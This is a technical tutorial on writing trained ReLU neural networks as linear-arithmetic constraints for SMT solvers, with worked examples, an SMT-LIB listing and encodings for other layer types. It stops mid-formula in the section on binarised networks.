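# Encoding a trained feedforward neural network as logical constraints for an SMT solver

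## The network, the formula and the solver

A trained feedforward neural network has fixed weights and computes its output from the input through multiplications, additions and one simple nonlinear step at each neuron. Anyone who has the weights can therefore write the whole network as a logical formula, neuron by neuron. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that decides whether a formula mixing Boolean logic with arithmetic has a solution. Given the network's formula, it can prove statements about every input in a region, for instance that two measurements determine a classification whatever the remaining measurements are. Engineers use the method to verify small controllers and classifiers, and researchers use it to explain individual predictions. Writing the formula is much easier than solving it in a reasonable time.

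### The network as a function

A feedforward network passes numbers through its layers in one direction. Number the layers 1 to L and write a⁽⁰⁾ = x for the input. Neuron i of layer k takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and adds a bias, which gives its pre-activation

zᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ aⱼ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + bᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾.

The neuron then applies an activation function to z to get its activation aᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾. The most important activation function here is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Its graph has two straight pieces, and a neuron's phase is the piece that its z falls on. A ReLU neuron is active when z > 0, which gives a = z, and inactive otherwise, which gives a = 0.

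The last layer of a classifier has one output per class and usually no activation function, and the predicted class is the one with the largest output. Many classifiers are trained with a softmax at the end, which turns the outputs into probabilities. Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues leave the softmax out of the formula in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification* because it preserves the order of the outputs and so does not change the predicted class.

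Their survey includes a network small enough to follow by hand. It has three inputs, each between 0 and 4, two hidden ReLU neurons, two outputs and no biases:

- z₁ = 2x₁ + x₃ and z₂ = −x₁ + x₂ − x₃
- a₁ = ReLU(z₁) and a₂ = ReLU(z₂)
- o₁ = a₁ − 4a₂ and o₂ = −a₁ + 4a₂

The network predicts class c₁ if o₁ ≥ o₂ and class c₂ otherwise. For the input (1, 1, 3), the pre-activations are 5 and −3, so the first neuron is active and the second is inactive. The outputs are 5 and −5, so the network predicts c₁.

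The decision function of a network is the function from inputs to the predicted class. Here a little algebra produces it as a formula: o₁ ≥ o₂ holds exactly when a₁ ≥ 4a₂, so the network predicts c₁ exactly when

ReLU(2x₁ + x₃) ≥ 4 · ReLU(−x₁ + x₂ − x₃).

A network with hundreds of neurons is too large to simplify this way by hand, but we don't need to, because the equations for the separate neurons, joined by "and", define the same function.

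### What a formula offers that testing does not

Running the network on a million inputs gives its class only at those points, and it may behave differently between them. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, faced this problem with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers had explored replacing its lookup table, which took more than 2 gigabytes of memory, with 45 small networks that together take less than 3 megabytes. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues judged that no number of simulations could rule out a faulty advisory, because the networks' inputs are continuous quantities such as distance and heading. A solver treats the inputs in the formula as unknowns, so it covers the whole region at once.

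The proof covers only the property that someone has stated formally. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, points out that no one can formalize what separates a handwritten 2 from a 7 in every style of handwriting. One can state a more modest requirement, such as that every image close to a given 3 (by some chosen measure) should also count as a 3.

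### Satisfiability and proof by refutation

A formula is satisfiable if some assignment of values to its variables makes it true, and unsatisfiable if none does. Monniaux (2016), in *A Survey of Satisfiability Modulo Theory*, uses this example:

(x ≥ 0 ∨ 2x + y ≥ 1) ∧ (y ≥ 0) ∧ (x + y ≤ −1).

This formula is unsatisfiable. Without the middle condition, y ≥ 0, it would be satisfiable, for example with x = 0 and y = −1. Solvers report these results as "unsat" and "sat". For a "sat" result, most can also give the satisfying values, which logicians call a model.

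The basic inequalities and equations in such a formula are called atoms. In linear real arithmetic, each atom compares a sum c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ with a constant, where the c's are rational numbers and the x's are real variables, so variables are never multiplied together. The standard name for the logic is QF_LRA, where QF stands for "quantifier-free", meaning the formula contains no "for all" or "there exists".

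Trained networks can be expressed in this logic because their weights are constants. Each product of a weight and an activation is a number times a variable, which is linear. If the weights were unknown, the formula would multiply variables together and fall outside the logic. The ReLU step is piecewise linear with two pieces, so an "or" between two linear cases expresses it exactly.

Most properties worth proving begin with "for all", as in "for all inputs in the region, the prediction is c₁". Refutation removes this quantifier by asserting that the property fails somewhere and having the solver search for an input where it does. The query is the conjunction of the formula for the network, the limits on the input and the negation of the property. If the query is unsatisfiable, no violating input exists, so the property holds throughout the region. If it is satisfiable, the solver's model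 contains an input that violates the property.

In the small network, suppose the claim is that x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3 guarantee a prediction of c₁ whatever x₂ is. The query fixes those two values, lets x₂ range from 0 to 4, and asserts o₂ > o₁, which amounts to 4a₂ > a₁. The first neuron has z₁ = 5, so a₁ = 5 and a₂ must exceed 1.25. If the second neuron is inactive, a₂ is 0. If it is active, a₂ equals x₂ − 4, which is at most 0. Since a₂ can't exceed 1.25 in either phase, the query is unsatisfiable and the claim is true. Without the condition on x₃, the claim is false, because the input (1, 4, 0) gives o₁ = −10 and o₂ = 10, and the network predicts c₂.

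A "sat" answer is easier to check than an "unsat" answer. As *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) notes, anyone can confirm a "sat" by running the input the solver returns through the network. An "unsat" is a statement about infinitely many inputs, so confirming it requires evidence from the solver's own procedure.

### The solver's loop

Most SMT solvers use a design called DPLL(T). DPLL stands for Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, whose search procedure for Boolean formulas the design builds on, and T stands for the theory, here linear real arithmetic. The design splits the work between a SAT solver, which handles only true-or-false variables, and a theory solver, which can only take lists of inequalities that must all hold together.

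Monniaux's formula illustrates the loop. The solver first replaces each atom with a Boolean variable: p for x ≥ 0, q for 2x + y ≥ 1, r for y ≥ 0 and s for x + y ≤ −1. This gives the Boolean skeleton (p ∨ q) ∧ r ∧ s, which contains no arithmetic. The SAT solver then looks for truth values that satisfy the skeleton. It must make r and s true, and it may also make p true.

The theory solver now receives the corresponding inequalities, x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and x + y ≤ −1, and looks for numbers that satisfy all three. It usually runs a version of the simplex method, the classical algorithm for linear programming. Dutertre and de Moura designed one such version in *A Fast Linear-Arithmetic Solver for DPLL(T)*. *Simplex with Sum of Infeasibilities for SMT* describes it as the core of linear arithmetic in nearly every leading solver of its time, including Z3, Yices, CVC4 and MathSAT. This version first introduces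 a variable for each sum in the formula, for example t = x + y. Asserting an atom then only puts a bound on a single variable, and retracting the atom only restores the old bound, so undoing a choice takes very little computation.

All variables start at 0. The bound t ≤ −1 fails, since t is 0, and the procedure looks for a variable it can move to bring t down. Lowering t means lowering x or y, but both already sit on their lower bound of 0. With no move left, the three inequalities contradict each other. (In a longer problem there often is a move. The procedure then adjusts a variable, rewrites its equations around the new values and tries again.)

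The theory solver returns the conflicting bounds, and the SAT solver turns them into a new clause, ¬p ∨ ¬r ∨ ¬s, which requires at least one of the three atoms to be false. This learned clause follows from the arithmetic, so adding it loses no solutions, and it prevents the search from trying the same combination again. Since r and s must be true, p must now be false, so q must be true. The theory solver checks 2x + y ≥ 1, y ≥ 0 and x + y ≤ −1 and finds another contradiction, so the SAT solver adds a second clause, ¬q ∨ ¬r ∨ ¬s. No truth values satisfy the skeleton with both clauses added, so the solver reports "unsat". If the theory solver had found numbers that satisfied the constraints for a complete choice of truth values at any stage, the answer would have been "sat", with those numbers as the model.

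In practice, solvers consult the theory solver on partial choices of truth values, before every atom has been assigned. They also try to keep the reasons for a conflict short, because a clause over three atoms rules out far more combinations than a clause over thirty. Dutertre and de Moura compared two of their solvers that produce minimal reasons with a predecessor that did not, and saw large improvements.

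For a network, the main Boolean choices are the phases of the neurons. Once the solver has fixed a phase for every ReLU neuron, each activation equals either z or 0, and the network becomes a single linear function of the input plus a constant. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, proves that a ReLU network is a collection of such functions, one for each pattern of phases that some input produces. The theory solver can decide any one pattern quickly, but N neurons have up to 2ᴺ patterns, so the learned clauses must rule out most of them many at a time for the search to finish.

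### Farkas' lemma

The contradictions above have a very compact proof. Write the three inequalities of the first conflict with "≤" throughout and add them up:

| Inequality | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| −x ≤ 0 | 1 |
| −y ≤ 0 | 1 |
| x + y ≤ −1 | 1 |
| Sum: 0 ≤ −1 | |

The variables cancel, leaving a false statement about numbers. Any solution of the three inequalities would also satisfy their sum, so there is no solution. The second conflict needs unequal multipliers. Adding −2x − y ≤ −1, −y ≤ 0 and twice x + y ≤ −1 gives 0 ≤ −3. The multipliers must not be negative, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it.

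By Farkas' lemma, this always works. If a finite system of linear inequalities Av ≤ b has no solution, then there is a list of multipliers y with y ≥ 0, yᵀA = 0 and yᵀb < 0. This means that no multiplier is negative, every variable cancels, and the weighted right-hand sides add up to a negative number. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) gives the classical form, in which either the system has a solution or such a list exists, but never both. If a strict inequality has a positive multiplier, the weighted right-hand sides can also add up to zero, because 0 < 0 is a contradiction.

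The same method shows that the harder branch of the earlier query is unsatisfiable. When the second neuron is active, the query requires 4(x₂ − 4) > 5, which is equivalent to −4x₂ < −21. Adding four times the domain bound x₂ ≤ 4 gives the contradiction 0 < −5.

Simplex produces the multipliers without extra computation, since they are the coefficients in the equation where it got stuck. A checker only has to add and multiply fractions exactly, so one can trust its result without trusting the solver. A query with several phase choices needs a tree of such proofs, with a branch for each phase and a list of multipliers at the end of every branch. Checking matters in practice because many specialized network verifiers compute with rounded numbers and occasionally return wrong answers. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier that writes its proofs in a standard format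 for an independent checker, which accepted more than 99% of them. For the one query the verifier got wrong, the proof showed which steps could have caused the error.

### From six neurons to explanations

*Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018) traces the first attempts to verify neural networks rigorously to the early 2000s, mostly for aircraft systems. It dates the practical line of work from a 2010 paper by Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella, who verified a network that predicts the position of the end of a robot arm from its six joint angles. The network had three hidden neurons and 141 training examples, according to *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"* (2016). Its activation function was a smooth curve, which linear arithmetic can only approximate, so Pulina and Tacchella checked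 a simpler model that allowed everything the network could do and possibly more. They refined this model whenever the solver found a counterexample that the network itself could not produce. The networks that solvers could handle grew slowly. Ehlers counts 6 neurons in the networks of 2010 and cites a pendulum controller from 2015 whose 26 neurons already strained a state-of-the-art solver.

ReLU networks, which spread with deep learning, can be encoded without approximation, but two 2017 papers showed that the resulting problems are still hard to solve. Ehlers called the encoding of a network for an SMT solver "straight-forward" and the resulting problems hard even for modern solvers. Katz and colleagues explained that a solver that treats each of n ReLU neurons as an ordinary "or" may have to split the problem into 2ⁿ cases, and in practice it often comes close. They gave general-purpose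 solvers four hours for each of eight simple queries about ACAS Xu networks with 300 ReLU neurons. Z3 and CVC4 finished none, and Yices and MathSAT finished two each. Katz and colleagues' own program, Reluplex, which builds the ReLU into the simplex procedure, finished all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Ehlers's tool, Planet, combines a SAT solver with a linear approximation of the whole network. Many specialized verifiers have followed, and Isac and colleagues observe that most modern ones no longer use the DPLL(T) design.

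General solvers are still used to explain predictions, where the networks are often small and the questions vary in form. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) represented a network as constraints to find the feature values that guarantee its prediction, which the heuristic explanation methods of the time could not do. Kolárik and colleagues now use an SMT solver's proof of "unsat" to find broader conditions, such as inequalities that relate several features. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) uses an optimization solver for the same kind of refutation query. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) adds the phases of the neurons inside the network to the search and leaves the choice of solver open.

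## Writing the constraints for a ReLU network, neuron by neuron

The formula for a ReLU network follows the order in which the network computes. It begins with the inputs, adds two constraints for each hidden neuron, and ends with the outputs and a comparison between them. This direct encoding represents every neuron exactly and does not fix any neuron's phase (active or inactive) in advance.

### The procedure

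1. Declare a real variable for each input and assert its domain. A measurement between 0 and 4 gets 0 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ 4, and a yes/no feature gets x = 0 ∨ x = 1.
2. For each hidden neuron, declare a variable z and assert z = w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ + b. The weights and the bias are numbers copied from the trained network, and a₁ to aₙ are the variables of the previous layer (for the first hidden layer, the inputs).
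3. Declare a variable a for the same neuron and assert that a = ReLU(z).
4. For each output, declare a variable o and assert its equation as in step 2, without an activation function. Then assert the comparison between outputs that the question calls for.

In *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022) apply these steps to two networks at once to check whether they always agree. For step 1, Kolárik and colleagues require every domain to be finite, because a network trained on a limited range of values can behave unpredictably far outside it.

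The formula for a network with 5 inputs, six hidden layers of 50 neurons and 5 outputs has 610 variables: 5 for the inputs, 5 for the outputs and two for each of the 300 hidden neurons. It has 300 ReLU constraints and 305 linear equations, which contain 13,000 weights in total. A short program can write it quickly. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that the formula's size grows only linearly with the number of neurons and connections. The book's encoding is longer because it gives each neuron separate input variables and adds an equation for every connection. Reusing the previous layer's variables, as in step 2, makes those equations unnecessary.

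The Python package Lantern, described in *Incorrect by Construction* (Papusha, Wu and colleagues, 2020), does this translation automatically. It reads a network from the machine-learning library PyTorch and produces variables and constraints for the solver Z3.

### Three ways to write the ReLU

Step 3 needs a constraint that holds exactly when a = max(z, 0). Three forms are common:

- If-then-else: a = ite(z > 0, z, 0)
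- Two linear cases: (z > 0 ∧ a = z) ∨ (z ≤ 0 ∧ a = 0)
- Inequalities and a choice: a ≥ 0 ∧ a ≥ z ∧ (a = 0 ∨ a = z)

The term ite(c, s, t) equals s if the condition c is true and t otherwise. Solvers usually replace it with a new variable and two implications, so it leads to the same case split as the second form.

It is less obvious that the third form's only solution is a = max(z, 0) for every z. If z > 0, then a ≥ z rules out a = 0, so a = z. If z ≤ 0, then a ≥ 0 allows a = z only when z = 0, so a must be 0.

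The third form's two inequalities hold in both phases, so the theory solver can use them from the start, whereas the second form puts no constraint on a until the solver has picked a case. Big-M constraints keep the same two inequalities and replace the "or" with a 0/1 variable.

Encodings differ on whether a neuron with z = 0 is active or inactive. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, counts it as inactive, Eleftheriadis and colleagues count it as active, and Gokavarapu allows both. All three are correct, because both phases give a = 0 when z = 0. Gokavarapu also proves that two phase patterns can both hold for the same input only if z = 0 at every neuron where they differ.

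Leaving z = 0 out of both cases is an error, and its effect depends on the form. With two implications, (z > 0 ⇒ a = z) ∧ (z < 0 ⇒ a = 0), neither condition applies at z = 0, so a can take any value. In the three-input network from the previous section, the input (1, 4, 3) gives z₁ = 5 and z₂ = 0. The solver could then choose a₂ = 2, which gives outputs of −3 and 3, and report class 2 for an input that the network puts in class 1. In the form with two linear cases, the same error means that no value of a satisfies the constraint at z = 0. The formula then excludes valid inputs, and the solver can answer "unsat" even though one of them violates the property.

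### Comparing the outputs

A final softmax contains exponentials, which linear arithmetic can't express, but the formula can omit the softmax because it preserves the order of the outputs. The exponential function is strictly increasing, and softmax divides every exp(oᵢ) by the same sum.

A classifier for two classes may instead have a single output o and a sigmoid, σ(o) = 1/(1 + exp(−o)), with a threshold on the resulting probability. The sigmoid is strictly increasing too, so σ(o) ≥ γ holds exactly when o ≥ ln(γ/(1 − γ)). For a threshold of 0.5 the condition is o ≥ 0. Docena, Wahl and colleagues (2021), in *Sensitive Samples Revisited*, translate a required probability of 80% into o ≥ 1.386 in this way. (The exact bound, ln 4, is irrational, so the formula has to use a nearby rational number.)

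No single linear inequality can express a probability threshold on a softmax with three or more classes, because the probability depends on a sum of exponentials. Linear conditions can still be sufficient to guarantee the threshold. With ten classes, class c has a probability of at least 80% if its pre-softmax output exceeds each of the other nine by at least ln 36, about 3.58.

Two outputs can also be equal, and the formula then has to agree with the program that picks the class. Bollig and Eleftheriadis and colleagues both give ties to the class with the lowest index. Under that rule the network predicts class c exactly when

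o_c > oⱼ for every j < c, and o_c ≥ oⱼ for every j > c.

The negation, which goes into the query when class c is the property to be proved, is

oⱼ ≥ o_c for some j < c, or oⱼ > o_c for some j > c.

Every input satisfies exactly one of these two conditions. Published encodings are often simpler. Papusha and colleagues express "the class is 7" by requiring the output for 7 to be strictly larger than all the others, which is safe when the aim is to find an input that clearly belongs to the class. Kolárik and colleagues express "the class is not c" by requiring some other output to be strictly larger than o_c, which counts every tie as class c. If someone used these two conditions as negations of each other, an input for which o_c tied for the largest output would satisfy neither.

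The small network predicts class 1 if o₁ ≥ o₂. Suppose the claim is that x₁ = 0 and x₃ = 0 guarantee class 2. With these values a₁ = 0 and a₂ = x₂, so the outputs are −4x₂ and 4x₂. The network predicts class 2 for every positive x₂, but at x₂ = 0 both outputs are 0 and it predicts class 1, so the claim is false. The correct negation, o₁ ≥ o₂, lets the solver find this input. With o₁ > o₂ instead, the query requires x₂ < 0, which is outside the domain, so the solver returns "unsat" and appears to prove the false claim.

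Outputs can tie throughout a whole region of the input space, not just on a thin boundary. The digit classifiers of Papusha and colleagues also have a ReLU after the last layer, and in such a network several outputs can be 0 at once across a region. A final ReLU has to stay in the formula because, unlike softmax, it can turn different values into equal ones.

### The three-input network in SMT-LIB

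SMT-LIB, the standard text format for SMT solvers, puts each operator before its arguments, so 2x₁ + x₃ becomes `(+ (* 2.0 x1) x3)`. The listing below encodes the three-input network and contains two queries about it. It defines the ReLU once and reuses the definition for each neuron, as Docena and colleagues do.

```
(set-option :produce-models true)
(set-logic QF_LRA)
(define-fun relu ((z Real)) Real (ite (> z 0.0) z 0.0))

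; inputs and their domains
(declare-const x1 Real)
(declare-const x2 Real)
(declare-const x3 Real)
(assert (and (<= 0.0 x1) (<= x1 4.0)))
(assert (and (<= 0.0 x2) (<= x2 4.0)))
(assert (and (<= 0.0 x3) (<= x3 4.0)))

; first hidden neuron
(declare-const z1 Real)
(declare-const a1 Real)
(assert (= z1 (+ (* 2.0 x1) x3)))
(assert (= a1 (relu z1)))

; second hidden neuron
(declare-const z2 Real)
(declare-const a2 Real)
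(assert (= z2 (- x2 x1 x3)))
(assert (= a2 (relu z2)))

; outputs
(declare-const o1 Real)
(declare-const o2 Real)
(assert (= o1 (- a1 (* 4.0 a2))))
(assert (= o2 (- (* 4.0 a2) a1)))

; negation of "the class is 1"
(assert (< o1 o2))
(check-sat)              ; answer: sat

; fix two of the three inputs
(assert (= x1 1.0))
(assert (= x3 3.0))
(check-sat)              ; answer: unsat
```

The first question is whether any input in the domain belongs to class 2. The solver returns "sat" and can also give an input such as (1, 4, 0) and the value of every neuron. The second question adds the constraints x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3. The solver returns "unsat", which agrees with the proof by hand in the previous section.

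Adding x₂ = 1 to the listing would restrict it to the single input (1, 1, 3). The equations would then allow only one value for each variable, with outputs of 5 and −5 as before, which contradicts o₁ < o₂. Without the assertion o₁ < o₂, the query would be satisfiable and the solver would return these values.

All the biases in this network are 0. A bias simply adds a constant to the equation for z. Eleftheriadis and colleagues use a neuron with weights −2 and 1, a bias of 1 and two inputs between 0 and 1, which in SMT-LIB is

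```
(assert (= z (+ (* (- 2.0) x1) x2 1.0)))
```

At (1, 0), z is −1, so the neuron is inactive. At (0, 0), z is 1, so the neuron is active. Without the bias, z would be 0 at (0, 0).

Biases can even be unknowns, and the formula stays linear because they are only added. Papusha and colleagues kept the weights fixed and had Z3 search for changes of at most 0.25 to each bias that would make a digit classifier classify a particular "1" as a "7" and still classify ten other chosen images correctly. The formula needs a separate copy of the network's constraints for each of the eleven images.

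### Why the formula matches the network

The encoding is correct if, for every input, the values the network computes are the only solution to the constraints from steps 2 to 4 (apart from the final comparison). The proof is by induction over the layers.

The claim holds for layer 0 because that layer is the input itself. Now suppose that the variables of layer k − 1 can take only the values that the network computes for that layer. In layer k, the right-hand side of each equation for z then equals the network's pre-activation, so z must equal it too. For a given z, each form of the ReLU constraint has exactly one solution, a = max(z, 0), so a must equal the network's activation. The claim therefore holds for layer k. The same argument applies to the output layer, without the ReLU step.

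Bollig proves the same result by using shared variables to join the formula for the first layers to the formula for the last layer, and adds that the translation takes polynomial time.

The proof shows that every run of the network is a solution of the formula, so an "unsat" answer means that no input violates the property. It also shows that every solution is a run of the network, so the input in a "sat" answer does violate the property. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* calls the first guarantee soundness and the second completeness. An over-approximation is sound but not complete. Both guarantees assume exact real arithmetic, whereas a network running on a computer rounds its results.

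Bollig's formula puts "there exist" in front of the internal variables. The solver's version can omit these quantifiers because satisfiability already means that suitable values exist. This works only if the query negates the property and not the network's constraints. If it negated those constraints, the solver could satisfy the formula by giving some z a wrong value, and a "sat" result would not show whether the network violates the property.

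### Auxiliary variables or inlining

The variables z and a are auxiliary: they name intermediate results, and the question is usually only about inputs and classes. The alternative is inlining, which substitutes each neuron's expression wherever a later neuron uses its value. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* writes the three-input network in this style. The first output becomes

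o₁ = ite(2x₁ + x₃ > 0, 2x₁ + x₃, 0) − 4 · ite(−x₁ + x₂ − x₃ > 0, −x₁ + x₂ − x₃, 0),

and the second output repeats the same two terms with opposite signs. Each weighted sum occurs twice within its ite, once in the condition and once as the value. The input variables therefore occur 20 times in the two output equations. With auxiliary variables, they occur only 5 times in the equations for the neurons.

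In a deeper network these factors multiply. The expression for a neuron with n inputs contains 2n copies of expressions from the previous layer, which in turn contain copies from the layer before that. In the example with 5 inputs and six layers of 50 neurons, the inputs appear 10 times in the expression for a first-layer neuron and 1,000 times in the expression for a second-layer neuron. Each further layer multiplies the number by 100, so it reaches 10¹¹ in the sixth. The version with auxiliary variables contains each of the 13,000 weights once.

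The same problem arises outside linear arithmetic. *A Polynomial-Size Logical Twin for Neural Networks* (Preto and Finger, 2026) encodes ReLU networks in Łukasiewicz logic, where truth values range from 0 to 1. An earlier method, by Zhang and Bölcskei, substituted each neuron's formula into the formulas of the next layer. Preto and Finger instead give each neuron's output its own variable and add "linking formulas" that equate it with an input of the next layer, to avoid repeating the neuron's formula. They also rescale the neurons to keep their outputs between 0 and 1, without adding any neurons. Together these steps keep the formula at polynomial size. On randomly generated networks, their method performed much better than the two alternatives they tested.

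Inlining does not always cause this growth, because most SMT solvers store identical subexpressions only once. If a program builds the network through a solver's programming interface, fifty neurons can share one stored copy of an earlier neuron's expression, and the inlined formula stays small in memory. The formula grows when the program prints it as plain text or copies it into a form without sharing. SMT-LIB's `let` construct avoids this by naming a repeated part within an expression. Auxiliary variables are the simplest way to ensure that repeated terms are shared, and they also make it easy to add a bound on a particular neuron or read its value from a solution.

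### Eliminating the internal variables

For the three-input network, we can instead remove z₁, z₂, a₁ and a₂, which leaves the decision function as a formula over only the inputs.

The network predicts class 1 when a₁ ≥ 4a₂. The first neuron is simple. Since x₁ and x₃ are never negative on the domain, z₁ = 2x₁ + x₃ is never negative either, and a₁ = 2x₁ + x₃ everywhere. The second neuron has two cases:

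| Second neuron | Holds when | a₂ | Condition for class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | x₂ ≤ x₁ + x₃ | 0 | 2x₁ + x₃ ≥ 0 |
| Active | x₂ > x₁ + x₃ | −x₁ + x₂ − x₃ | 6x₁ + 5x₃ ≥ 4x₂ |

The condition in the first row is always true, so every input with x₂ ≤ x₁ + x₃ belongs to class 1. The condition in the second row comes from moving the x₁ and x₃ terms of 2x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4(−x₁ + x₂ − x₃) to the left.

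The two cases also merge into one. If x₂ ≤ x₁ + x₃, then 4x₂ ≤ 4x₁ + 4x₃, and this is at most 6x₁ + 5x₃ because x₁ and x₃ are not negative. Every input in the first row therefore satisfies the inequality in the second row as well. On the whole domain, the network predicts class 1 exactly when

6x₁ + 5x₃ ≥ 4x₂.

The sample (1, 1, 3) satisfies this inequality, since 21 ≥ 4, but the input (1, 4, 0) does not, since 6 < 16. Fixing x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3 makes the left side 21. Since 4x₂ is at most 16, the inequality then holds for every allowed x₂, which confirms the second answer from the listing.

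This formula reduces questions about the network to simple arithmetic. Kolárik and colleagues give x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4 as a condition that guarantees class 1, which is correct because 6x₁ + 5x₃ is then at least 20. The condition 6x₁ + 5x₃ ≥ 16 also guarantees class 1 and is broader, since it covers inputs such as x₁ = 2 and x₃ = 1, whose sum is only 3. No condition on x₁ and x₃ alone can be broader still, because x₂ can be as large as 4.

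The simplification depends on the domain. At (−1, −1, 0), which lies outside the domain, both activations are 0 and the tie goes to class 1, but the inequality would require −6 ≥ −4, which is false.

For a larger network, removing the internal variables is still easy within a single phase pattern. Gokavarapu gives a formula for it. Let Wₖ be the matrix of weights of layer k, bₖ the vector of its biases, and Dₖ a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. Then

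a⁽ᵏ⁾ = Dₖ(Wₖa⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + bₖ),

and substituting one layer into the next gives the outputs in terms of the inputs. The inequalities for the phases become inequalities on the inputs in the same way. In general, though, the decision function needs these formulas for every pattern that some input produces, and the cases rarely merge as neatly as they did above.

Schlüter and Nolte (2022), in *Introduction to Symbolic Execution of Neural Networks*, turn a ReLU network into a program with one "if" for each hidden neuron and follow every path through it with the inputs left as symbols. The paths form a decision tree that tests linear inequalities on the inputs and has a linear function at each leaf. Their example network has two inputs and seven hidden neurons, and its tree has 13 leaves after they remove contradictory paths. A tree can have as many leaves as there are phase patterns, and they consider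 an exact description of every region infeasibly large for most networks of interest, which have at least a hundred neurons.

Solvers avoid building this tree by keeping the internal variables. Choosing a phase then only places a bound on one variable, z ≤ 0 or z > 0, which the simplex procedure can add and withdraw with little computation. The solver can also learn, for example, that two neurons can't both be active, and that one clause rules out a quarter of all phase patterns. It only has to consider the patterns that are relevant to the query. Once the listing fixes x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3, for instance, the second neuron can only be inactive.

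## Encoding other activation functions and layer types

The constraints from the previous section also work for any layer built from linear pieces. Linear arithmetic can express step functions too, and some networks that use them can be encoded in Boolean logic alone. Sigmoid, tanh and attention layers cannot be expressed exactly in linear arithmetic, so they require either a richer logic or an approximation.

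### Layers that stay in linear arithmetic

Leaky ReLU multiplies a negative pre-activation by a small constant α, often 0.01, instead of replacing it with 0. Hard tanh returns the pre-activation z unchanged if it is between −1 and 1, and otherwise returns the nearer of those two limits. ReLU6 does the same with the limits 0 and 6. Max-pooling, which is common in image classifiers, outputs the largest of a small group of activations.

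| Function | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU | (z > 0 ∧ a = z) ∨ (z ≤ 0 ∧ a = αz) |
| Hard tanh | (z < −1 ∧ a = −1) ∨ (−1 ≤ z ≤ 1 ∧ a = z) ∨ (z > 1 ∧ a = 1) |
| ReLU6 | (z < 0 ∧ a = 0) ∨ (0 ≤ z ≤ 6 ∧ a = z) ∨ (z > 6 ∧ a = 6) |
| Max-pooling over a₁, …, aₖ | a ≥ a₁ ∧ … ∧ a ≥ aₖ ∧ (a = a₁ ∨ … ∨ a = aₖ) |

Papusha and colleagues encode both ReLU and hard tanh, and point out that any other piecewise linear activation works the same way. But each extra piece adds a phase, so N hard-tanh neurons have up to 3ᴺ phase patterns.

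A max-pooling neuron has one phase for each of its inputs. A tool that only knows ReLU can still handle it, because max(a₁, a₂) = a₁ + ReLU(a₂ − a₁), but a group of four inputs then takes three ReLUs, with up to eight phase patterns instead of four. Ehlers wanted to avoid this detour, so Planet supports max-pooling directly, with a Boolean variable for each connection into the neuron. It also uses an inequality that holds in every phase. If lᵢ is a lower bound on aᵢ, then

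a ≤ (a₁ + … + aₖ) − (l₁ + … + lₖ) + max(l₁, …, lₖ).

When the inputs come from ReLU neurons, every lᵢ can be 0, and the inequality reduces to the fact that the largest of several non-negative numbers is at most their sum.

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights over an image and computes the same weighted sum at every position:

zᵢⱼ = Σₚ Σ_q wₚ_q xᵢ₊ₚ,ⱼ₊_q + b.

In the formula, each output position of a convolutional layer is an ordinary neuron in which most weights are 0 and the others repeat across positions, so Ehlers gives these layers no special treatment. A 3 × 3 grid on a 28 × 28 image produces 26 × 26 = 676 equations with 9 weights each, or 6,084 weights in total, compared with 529,984 for a fully connected layer of the same size. If a ReLU follows each position, the solver still has 676 phases to choose.

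Residual connections add the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one. This adds one more variable to a linear equation, for example zᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ aⱼ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + bᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ + aᵢ⁽ᵏ⁻²⁾. The encoding requires only that the neurons can be computed in some order, so connections can skip layers.

Batch normalisation rescales each pre-activation by a mean μ and a variance v. During training these depend on the current batch of examples, but in the finished network they are constants, as are the learned scale γ and shift β and the small safety term ε:

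z′ = γ(z − μ)/√(v + ε) + β.

A batch normalisation layer can be folded into the neuron before it. With s = γ/√(v + ε), the neuron's new weights are s·w and its new bias is s(b − μ) + β. For example, a neuron with weights 2 and 1, no bias, μ = 1, v + ε = 4, γ = 3 and β = 0.5 has s = 1.5, so its weights become 3 and 1.5 and its bias becomes −1. The square root is usually irrational, so the folded weights need rounding. If the normalisation comes after the activation function, it can be folded into the next layer's weights and biases instead.

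### Step functions and binarised networks

A sign neuron outputs 1 if z ≥ 0 and −1 otherwise, and a step neuron outputs 1 or 0. The constraint for a sign neuron has two linear cases:

(z ≥ 0 ∧ a = 1) ∨ (z < 0 ∧ a = −1).

Unlike a ReLU, a sign neuron is discontinuous at z = 0, so the formula must give the same output there as the program that runs the network.

In a binarised network, the weights and the signals between neurons are all 1 or −1. Each product of a weight and an input is then 1 if the two agree and −1 if they differ. If m of a neuron's n inputs agree with their weights,

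z = m − (n − m) + b = 2m − n + b,

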